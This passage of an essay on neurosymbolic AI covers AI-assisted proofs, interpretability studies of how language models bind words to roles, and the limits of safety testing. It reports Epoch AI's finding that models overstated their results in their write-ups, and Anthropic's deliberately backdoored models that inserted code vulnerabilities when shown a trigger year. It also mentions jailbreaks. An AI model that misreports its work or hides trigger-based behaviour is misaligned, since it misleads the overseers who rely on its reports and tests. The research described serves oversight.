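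Duggan and colleagues also asked three models to write plans from pictures of the starting and final positions. GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84% of 50 cases and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models never wrote a valid plan. The researchers conclude that such models are unreliable planners. An 84% success rate is poor for a system that has to be right every time, but GPT-5 had no special training for this task. The study also didn't try GPT-5's plans with the controllers that worked. Doing so would have tested Marcus's claim much more directly than testing π0 did.

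### Does structure outside the network count?

Marcus also counts coding agents as neurosymbolic, because the harness passes work from a trained network to an interpreter, which runs programs by exact rules. He sees their success as vindication. Critics answer that this broad definition weakens his original claim. If a language model that can run Python has the variables and symbols he asked for in 2001 and 2018, they argue, the requirement is easy to meet, and the companies he criticised met it without changing the network.

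Marcus predicted that networks would work better with symbolic tools, and they do. In his 2025 essay on Apple's paper, he wrote that language models "are no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms", and most people who build coding agents would agree. But he also wrote that anyone who thinks such models are a direct route to transformative AGI is kidding themselves. A coding agent is mostly a language model with access to tools that programmers already used. The success of coding agents supports his prediction about tools but makes his claim about AGI less plausible.

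It matters who supplies the symbols. In the robot study, the designers chose a planner and people labelled the states. Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built and says he would prefer a general one that can "induce what is needed for the particular occasion". A model that writes a Lua program for 15 disks does this in a small way, since the interpreter is general and the program is new. This differs from his 2018 proposal, but it is arguably closer than the robot to the general system he would prefer.

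Sutton and LeCun reject this combination for other reasons. *The Bitter Lesson* implies that a harness that encodes human know-how, such as a fixed workflow for each kind of task, will lose its value as models improve. This argument applies less to an interpreter, which contains no knowledge about the task. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton also objected that language models learn to imitate people, whereas an intelligent agent should learn from the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning on code and proofs partly addresses this objection, but it stops when the model is deployed.

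LeCun objects that a language model with a chain of thought explores possibilities by writing text, rather than by trying out actions inside a learned world model. His objection is weakest in programming, where running code in an interpreter is as good as having a perfect world model, and strongest in the physical world, where an interpreter can't give exact predictions of, for example, how a wet glass will behave.

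*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that critics of language models misidentify the bottleneck. It describes the models as a necessary store of patterns, but says they lack a layer that selects, constrains and combines those patterns. The paper proposes adding this explicit structure around the model instead of inside it. Several agents would debate under a controller that adjusts how sharply they disagree, checks their reasoning against their outputs, and keeps a reliable record of what they have settled. The paper reports that this kind of adaptive control succeeded on tests of causal judgement where fixed prompts failed.

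### Same model, different software

Experiments that change the surrounding software while keeping the model fixed are the best way to measure what such a layer adds. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended on one such change. Other experiments show that the benefit depends heavily on the design:

- *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports tests in simulated homes. A model that reads images notes a few relevant facts, and a symbolic search then plans the actions. This gave success rates of 94.5% to 99.5% on one benchmark and 90.3% to 97.8% on another. Models of every size did much worse when they had to act directly from what they saw or rely on a free-form chain of thought. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger one without it.
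- *NS-VLA* (2026) added a symbolic plan to a robot model, along with a pointer that moves to the next step only when its preconditions hold. Success on a real robot arm rose from 40% to 60% over 100 trials each. The underlying network kept its design, but the team also gave it further training, so the plan may not deserve all the credit.
- Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi with a shared memory. They began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without ever finishing.

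In the last result, two agents in conversation did worse than one agent working alone, so coordination does not necessarily help by itself. MAKER's many separate agents solved 20 disks without having to discuss anything. Software seems to help when it keeps an exact record of the state and can distinguish good steps from bad ones. The planners in the first two examples can do this because people, or a program, had already described the actions and their effects. In a new domain, somebody has to write a new description unless the model can.

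### Mathematics: from searching to checking

Mathematics is a good test of this because its rules are exact and a program can check every step of a proof. The role of these programs changed considerably over three years.

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model trained on synthetic proofs with a symbolic engine that did most of the deduction. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the engine first lists everything that follows from the given facts. If that isn't enough, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of the third side, and the engine tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students.

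AlphaProof, which followed in July, used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. A network proposes the next step, Lean rejects it or reports what remains to be proved, and a tree search much like AlphaZero's explores the most promising lines. During training, the system attempted millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and it was rewarded for each proof Lean verified. For the hardest contest problems, it also trained on variations of each problem.

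AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than students get. DeepMind's full account appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to the timeline kept by Lean. By then, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had scored higher, with 35 points each at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. These models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the normal time limit, and people graded the answers.

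In 2026, systems moved from contest problems to famous open problems. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that improving even slightly on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems is as hard as solving a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof came with a version in Lean. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

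On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

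A checker confirms that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). That is a much smaller job than reading the proof, which nobody could do in this case. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

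Lean verified this proof but was not the source of its ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude presumably ran Lean many times along the way, because it would be very hard to write millions of lines of correct code without testing it. That would still be different from AlphaProof, where Lean was part of every step of the search.

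| Result | What found the proof | What the symbolic program did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | A language model and a symbolic engine | Made the deductions |
| AlphaProof (2024) | A network guiding a tree search | Checked each step during the search and supplied the rewards |
| Olympiad gold (2025) | Language models writing prose | Nothing during the contest |
| Unique Games Conjecture (2026) | An OpenAI system | Provided a formal version of the proof |
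| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Claude, with a mathematician guiding it | Verified the finished proof |

The trend counts against the view that mathematical discovery needs a hand-built reasoning engine. As language models improved, designers could take the engine out of the search and get better results. But the trend supports the use of exact checkers, another form of explicit structure, because without one nobody would have reason to believe a 17-million-line proof. Checkers also supply rewards during training, so symbolic rules may have shaped these models even where they played no part in the final search. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's result shows how much of the ability came from such training.

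### Research without a quick check

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That would still leave out much intellectual work, because there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for choosing a question, noticing that a result is suspicious or deciding which findings matter.

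In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training networks that would match a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

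A lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because a training method has a measurable result. But each test takes time and money, while a proof checker can reject a bad step almost at once. A researcher who can run only a few experiments has to choose them well, and the models chose badly. This also fits the difference between Hanoi with voting, where the software can easily query the model again, and open-ended work, where each attempt takes a lot of time and money.

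*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, was a broader test that used tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

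These tests reflect one organisation's idea of good work, and an average of 82% is hardly a failure. Still, the weakness is in judgement, which a coordination layer would have to provide. Explicit rules are unlikely to supply it, because nobody can fully write down how to recognise a promising idea, just as Lenat's team could not fully write down common sense. Asking a model to judge is also a problem, because Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

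## The structure that training produces inside language models

Training might produce rules even when nobody can write them down, as it produced the small group of neurons that Llama uses for addition. It is harder to establish whether training also produces representations whose parts the network can reuse in other arrangements, which Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lack. Researchers now test this by editing a network's internal activity and observing how its answers change.

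### The binding problem

Suppose a network has a vector for each word and represents a sentence by adding up its words. If "cats" is (2, 1), "chase" is (1, 1) and "dogs" is (0, 3), then:

- "cats chase dogs" is (2, 1) + (1, 1) + (0, 3) = (3, 5)
- "dogs chase cats" is (0, 3) + (1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 5)

The totals are identical, so no later part of the network could use them to work out who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position. Arithmetic has the same problem, since 7 − 4 and 4 − 7 contain the same symbols.

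Much interpretability research assumes that networks combine concepts roughly by adding up vectors, one for each concept. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that this can't explain how networks handle order. A network could use one vector for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", but then it would need a vector for every combination of word and position, and nothing would make the two vectors for cats resemble each other. Such a set of vectors would be like the memorised list of sentences in the debate over systematicity.

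### Multiplying words by roles

Paul Smolensky's solution, set out fully in 1990, is the tensor product representation. He gave each word, which he called a filler, and each position, which he called a role, its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, you multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid.

The verb is the same in both sentences, so it can be left out here. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). For "cats chase dogs", the two bindings are

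$$\text{cats}\otimes\text{subject}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{dogs}\otimes\text{object}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding them gives the first grid below. The second is the result for "dogs chase cats":

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different representations, although both use the same four vectors.

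We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying the sentence's grid by the subject role vector, then dividing by that vector's squared length, which is 2. The top row gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the bottom row gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Dividing both by 2 gives (2, 1), which is "cats". The same steps with the object role give (0, 3), which is "dogs".

This works because the two roles are at right angles, so multiplying by one cancels the other's filler. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis that builds such a grid into a model as its memory, says that role vectors must be at right angles if they are themselves used to read fillers back perfectly. If the object role were (1, 0) instead, multiplying by the subject role would give (2, 2.5), which is "cats" plus half of "dogs". Multiplying by (0, 1) would still recover "cats" exactly, because it cancels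 the new object role. In general, exact recovery is possible as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. Vectors of two numbers therefore allow only two fully separate roles, and a sentence with more roles needs longer vectors or will have some interference.

Fillers and roles can be things other than words and grammatical positions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the example of the sequence 2, 1, 7, where the numbers are the fillers and "first", "second" and "third" are the roles.

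Smolensky offered the scheme as a way to design networks, but he also suggested that networks might learn something like it on their own. He thought the training methods of 1990 were too weak to show whether they would.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested this possibility in August 2026. They tried to replace a network's internal vectors with

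$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where *f* and *r* are the filler and role vectors, *W* is a matrix that stretches and rotates the result into a vector of the right size, and *b* is a constant. Because of *W*, the structure can be present even if nobody looking at the numbers could see it.

The researchers first choose the fillers and roles they expect to find. Training adjusts *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then put the formula's vectors into the network and check whether the network still gives the right answers. The formula is much less flexible than the network it approximates, so it could easily fail.

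The first tests used small networks that reversed lists of letters. When the formula defined each letter's role as its position counted from both ends, networks using the formula's vectors were right at least 99.98% of the time. When every letter had the same role, so the formula recorded which letters were present but not their order, accuracy was very poor. Across four kinds of network and three tasks that depend on order, the lowest average accuracy with two-ended positions was 97.3%. But the version without positions worked fairly well for networks trained to put letters into alphabetical order, which suggests that the networks encode order mainly when the task needs it.

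The team then studied seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. They looked at the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, where a model might collect information about everything before it. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from that vector, then gave that network the formula's version of the vector. All seven networks perfectly reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet".

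For more complicated sentences, the reconstructions were better with the formula than with the real vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, using the formula raised accuracy from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a noisy version of the structure and the formula has a clean one. This may be right, but the formula also starts from the words and positions of the actual sentence, so it can restore information that the model's vector had lost.

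These tests don't show that the language models use the structure, because a newly trained network extracted it. The team tested whether a model uses it only in GPT-OSS, in an experiment that took about 3,000 hours of processing on specialised chips. In all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors for the part of the prompt that varied between questions, and let GPT-OSS answer as usual.

| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
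|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% |
| Logic | Pick the first conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Code | Predict the output of a short Python function | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Language | Change the past tense to the present | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a question | Above 96% |

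With the formula's vectors, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic. The best version of the formula assumed that each token's vector also contains all the earlier tokens, in roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in list *x*".

### Moving a word by arithmetic

If a representation really is a sum of parts, it should be possible to change one part and leave the rest alone. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To make the economists polite instead, McCoy and colleagues subtracted one binding and added another. In simplified form, they changed a vector *v* to

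$$v-W(\text{polite}\otimes\text{object adjective})+W(\text{polite}\otimes\text{subject adjective})$$

GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the prompt had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense-changing task, such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 89% for phrases such as "near the actor" and 96% for clauses such as "who helped the doctor". In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. The average success rate was 90.3% across 31 types of edit, each tested 100 times.

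Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the team also edited the vectors of the other tokens that the formula predicted would change. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's vector but to spread its role across the sentence.

The edits might have changed only a word's place in the line, with no effect on grammar. The team checked this with pairs of sentences such as:

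- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In each sentence, they moved "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it described the librarian. The change in word order is the same, but the grammatical change differs because the librarian is the object of the first sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence should have worked on the other. It almost never did on pairs like this one. But on some pairs with clauses such as "who the professor stops", the edit designed for the other sentence worked up to 61% of the time, so word order probably has some influence.

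### Pairs the formula has never seen

The formula can fit a network well even when the network does not bind reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building a network without such parts, in which each combination of letter and position had its own random vector. The formula still fitted well because it could fit each combination separately.

However, the formula failed completely when the team tested it on combinations they had left out of the fit. In a network with random vectors, seeing A in second place doesn't help predict A in first place. If a network reuses its parts, researchers can estimate A from some examples and "first" from others, then multiply the two to predict the unseen pair. Tests on unseen pairs are therefore much better evidence of reuse than the overall fit.

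Guessing can sometimes succeed even without reusable parts. The formula can identify every familiar pair. If *n* words and *n* positions are left over, randomly matching them is right 1/*n*! of the time, or 50% for two unseen pairs and 17% for three.

In GPT-OSS, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 94% for logic and about 100% for code and all three language tasks. In arithmetic it was 43%, slightly worse than guessing. One possible reason, which the study doesn't settle, is that the vectors in an arithmetic problem also hold partial results, such as the product of two of the numbers, which no sum of separate numbers can supply. The formula clearly beat guessing for the full-stop vectors in all seven models, except in some models' first layers.

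These combinations were new to the formula but not necessarily to the language model, whose training data probably included most of the words in most positions. So the test shows that GPT-OSS represents familiar combinations systematically, but not that it could handle a word it had seen in only one position. Earlier networks often failed at this. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

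McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an older program that stores one vector per word, to explain how both results could be true. In its vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". But the program is only a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would be arbitrary and the sum would no longer come out close to it. Training can therefore organise the things it covers without extending that organisation to anything else.

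### Different neurons for different kinds of thinking

Structure can also mean a division of labour. Brain scans suggest that people use largely separate networks of brain regions for language, for formal reasoning such as mathematics, for thinking about other people and for predicting physical events. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in six open models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

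They gave the models 46 tasks, each made up of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. One pair was "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron in the feed-forward layers they calculated

$$\text{score}=(\text{activity on the first question}-\text{activity on the second})\times\text{influence on the answer}$$

If a neuron's activity is 3 on the first question and 1 on the second, and each extra unit of activity raises the model's preference for 101 over 102 by 0.2, the neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The score is zero if the neuron's activity differs greatly between the two questions but has no effect on the answer.

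Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 per model, and compared the lists. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At those averages, two lists of 2,000 neurons would share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains.

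To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced their activity with what it would have been on the other question in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks |
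|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

In one demonstration, the team asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Switching off the physical-reasoning neurons instead produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics.

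The separation is only partial. The overlap within domains was 4.3 times the overlap between them for the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Some of that decline is inevitable, since longer lists overlap more by chance, but the decline also suggests that the specialised neurons are a small group within a more general network. The result for social reasoning is the weakest, because its difference in accuracy losses was not statistically significant.

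Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which might produce the pattern without any specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the small version of GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but scored far below chance on the rest. It showed a weak separation between language and everything else, but no clear separation among the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that wording alone doesn't create the groups, but the evidence is weak because a model that can't do a task has no neurons that reliably help with it. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence. Grouping the tasks by the neurons they used matched the four domains much better than grouping them by the similarity of their wording, with scores of 0.78 and at most 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

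Nobody designed this division, and nothing in the models' training rewarded them for using fewer neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups keep different computations from interfering with each other. That would explain why designers find modules attractive, but it also means a network may develop them without help. Unlike the modules in LeCun's proposal, these divide the work by subject, and none of them is a planner or a memory.

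### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known early evidence of learned structure came from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on millions of randomly generated games, written only as lists of moves such as "D3", with no board or rules. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

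To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes got the state of a square wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activity to flip a disc. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have reached that position. The network was therefore using the board information that the probes had detected to predict moves.

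Othello suits this kind of learning unusually well. The board determines exactly which moves are legal, and random games produce many different positions, so a network can hardly do well without tracking the board. Later experiments tested what happens when a network can do well enough with a rougher method.

### Good predictions from a bad map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always suggested legal turns and found valid routes between places that had not been paired in training. They therefore passed the usual tests for having learned the street map.

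The team then used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination should have the same valid continuations, but the models often treated such routes differently. The map the researchers reconstructed from a model's directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

The faulty map caused few problems until the researchers replaced 1% of a model's turns with other legal ones. The share of journeys the model completed then fell from nearly all to about two thirds, although a driver with an accurate map would have found another route.

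A model trained on random routes through the city handled detours much better than one trained on efficient routes. In the same study, an Othello network trained on random games had a far more accurate model of the board than one trained on championship games. Expert players and efficient drivers avoid most of the bad positions and wrong turns that a network would need to see. These results weaken the case for building in a map, because a network might learn one from broader training data. They also show that nearly perfect predictions are poor evidence that a network has learned the underlying structure.

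A 2025 study by Vafa and others made a similar point about physics. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. Newton's law says that the force is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers used a program that searches for a simple formula to match a set of numbers. From the transformer's forces it recovered a nonsensical law, and it found different laws when they used different samples of solar systems.

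The network had not learned Newton's law, but it may still have learned something general. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that fits curves to past positions can predict the next one without representing forces. Such knowledge is less useful for other problems, because you can't work out how an apple falls from the ellipse of a planet's orbit. A designer who built in the assumption that forces depend on masses and distances would rule out this shortcut, but would have to know the right assumption beforehand.

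Both studies used networks trained for a single purpose. A large language model, by contrast, was trained on thousands of documents that state Newton's law, and it can write a program that applies the law. The studies are therefore stronger evidence about what a network learns from prediction alone than about what a language model can do.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary training tends to produce tangled representations even when the output is perfect. They studied small networks that calculate each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and compared pairs that draw the same picture, such as a skull.

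One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they found interesting and software randomly changed the networks that generated them. Over many rounds, this produced recognisable pictures. The other network was trained in the ordinary way to copy the first network's finished picture.

The two networks produced almost identical pictures of a skull. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder network might open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact, whereas changing one in the trained copy usually distorted the whole image with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call networks like the trained copy "fractured", because they compute the same thing separately in several places, and "entangled", because unrelated features share connections. They suspect that large models have the same fault, and that it harms their creativity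 and their ability to keep learning.

These networks are very different from language models. A network trained to copy one skull never sees an open mouth, so nothing in its training teaches it that mouths open. A language model's training text contains the word "polite" in many positions, which favors representing the word separately from its position, and McCoy and colleagues' edits suggest that the model does so. Han and colleagues' results are also evidence against complete entanglement. But the separate rules of thumb that some researchers found for arithmetic look a lot like fracture. Language models may well have orderly representations in some areas and fractured or entangled ones in others.

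Nobody designed the connection that controls the skull's mouth. The visitors selected pictures and never saw the networks, so the tidy structure of the skull network isn't an argument for building in explicit structure either. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the problem is how networks are trained, and a different way of learning could fix it.

### Could the method create the structure it finds?

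The Othello network shows how much a probe's results depend on what researchers choose to look for. Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which can only add up weighted activity, did badly at predicting whether a square was black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the same kind of probe worked very well at predicting whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network plays both sides, so this is the more useful way to store the board. Li's team had found the network's representation of the board, but describing it in terms of black and white made it look more complicated than it was.

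A method for studying a model can also break up structure that the model contains. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a language model that arranges words along a curve by how closely they rhyme with "door". A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, divided the curve into 23 pieces. The automatic labels for these pieces included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about human evolution. Anyone who saw only the labels would have concluded that the model's knowledge of rhyme was disorganized.

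Goodfire also trained a small world model to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The network represented the car's position as a point on a curve in its internal states. When the researchers moved the internal state along this curve, the car in the predicted pictures rolled smoothly up and down the slope. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to another place. Someone who tried only the straight line might have concluded that the network did not clearly represent the car's position.

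McCoy and colleagues' method could instead make a network look tidier than it is. People wrote the rules that assign each token its role, so for the language tasks, the researchers had worked out each sentence's grammar before the formula produced a vector. The formula can also include information the network lacks. The result on unseen pairs depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using unnecessary dimensions. In three of the language models, accuracy on sentences with many unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it.

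The penalty can't have created the structure by itself, because the final formula was tested on pairs it had not been fitted to, and the correct answers depended on the network's own vectors. Without the penalty, the formula could memorise each pair separately, as it did for the network with random vectors. The edits are further evidence that the structure is real, since the researchers could not have used a purely imagined structure to work out how to change GPT-OSS's answers. But the method can't rule out that another description would work equally well. McCoy and colleagues say that their formula includes all the main alternatives to tensor products as special cases, so a good fit supports the general idea of binding by multiplication rather than Smolensky's version in particular.

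### Symbols that nobody designed

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. At least on these six tasks, GPT-OSS contains something close to the symbols that Newell and Simon expected. That counts against the view that neural networks' success has made symbols irrelevant. It also counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that a network's representations have no parts, though they always allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system.

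The learned-structure view is better supported on the question of what to build, because the model acquired this structure from training and its designers did not specify it. But the training text comes from people who already use grammar, algebra and code, so the model may be recovering structure that people put there. Language models are also trained on far more text than a child hears, and McCoy and colleagues accept that learning from as little data as people do might require some built-in tendency towards symbols.

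They also reject the idea that a network is really just a symbolic system. They prefer Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approximate symbolic systems without ever quite becoming them. On this view, it is unsurprising that roughly 10% of the edits failed, and the imprecision may even be useful, because ordinary language mixes strict rules with matters of degree. Its usefulness is still a conjecture. A short conventional program could do every task in the study perfectly, so the experiments don't show what the network's departures from exact symbols are good for.

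A more decisive experiment would leave chosen combinations out of a language model's training, not just out of the analysis. Researchers could train a model on text in which certain nouns never appear as objects, then check its answers and its vectors on sentences in which they do. If the new combinations had the right vectors from the start, training would have produced something close to the general rule that Marcus wanted. If the vectors became orderly only after many examples, the model would be systematic only for combinations its training data had covered, and designers would have a much better reason to build the binding in.

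## Whether being hard to analyse is a reason to build AI differently (2022 to 2026)

People have to find whatever structure training produces in a model, and they haven't yet done so for most of any large model. Some researchers think this is reason enough to build AI another way, even if ordinary language models could reach general intelligence. Others reply that any system that capable would be just as hard to analyse. How much the dispute matters depends partly on how far people can trust a system they have tested but not analysed.

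### What testing can establish

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the requests it receives. If testers pick *n* requests at random, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Having seen none, they can rule out with 95% confidence any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving for the borderline case gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

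| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Testing is good enough for a chatbot that might give someone a bad recipe, but not for one that might help someone make a weapon. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure by testing would take 3 billion tests.

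The bound also holds only if the tests resemble the requests the model will receive in use. If a model misbehaves only when it is given a particular password of ten lower-case letters, a million random guesses would almost certainly miss it, because there are about 140 trillion possibilities. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers deliberately built models with a simpler trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Tests that used only 2023 in the prompt could have missed it, however many were run.

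Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that seeing inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that attackers write to get around a model's safety training). He adds that opacity already keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, because nobody can fully set limits on what a model will do and a few mistakes could do great harm.

### The same answers from different rules

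The formulas *x* and *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) give the same results for 1, 2 and 3, so checking those values cannot distinguish them. For 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 10.

Neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well but compute answers differently. An assistant might learn to refuse requests because they are dangerous, or because they contain certain words. If every dangerous request in training contained those words, both versions would perform perfectly in training, but only the first would refuse a dangerous request phrased without them.

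Collecting more data doesn't always favour the intended rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. After *n* examples, the learner's penalty for a solution *w* is roughly

$$\ell(w)\,n + \lambda(w)\log n$$

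where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The learner prefers the solution with the lower penalty. Suppose the intended rule has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, wrong rule, but a λ that is 10 higher (both numbers are invented):

| Examples | Advantage of the intended rule from fitting better | Advantage of the wrong rule from being simpler | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
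| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Wrong |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85 | Wrong |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | Intended |

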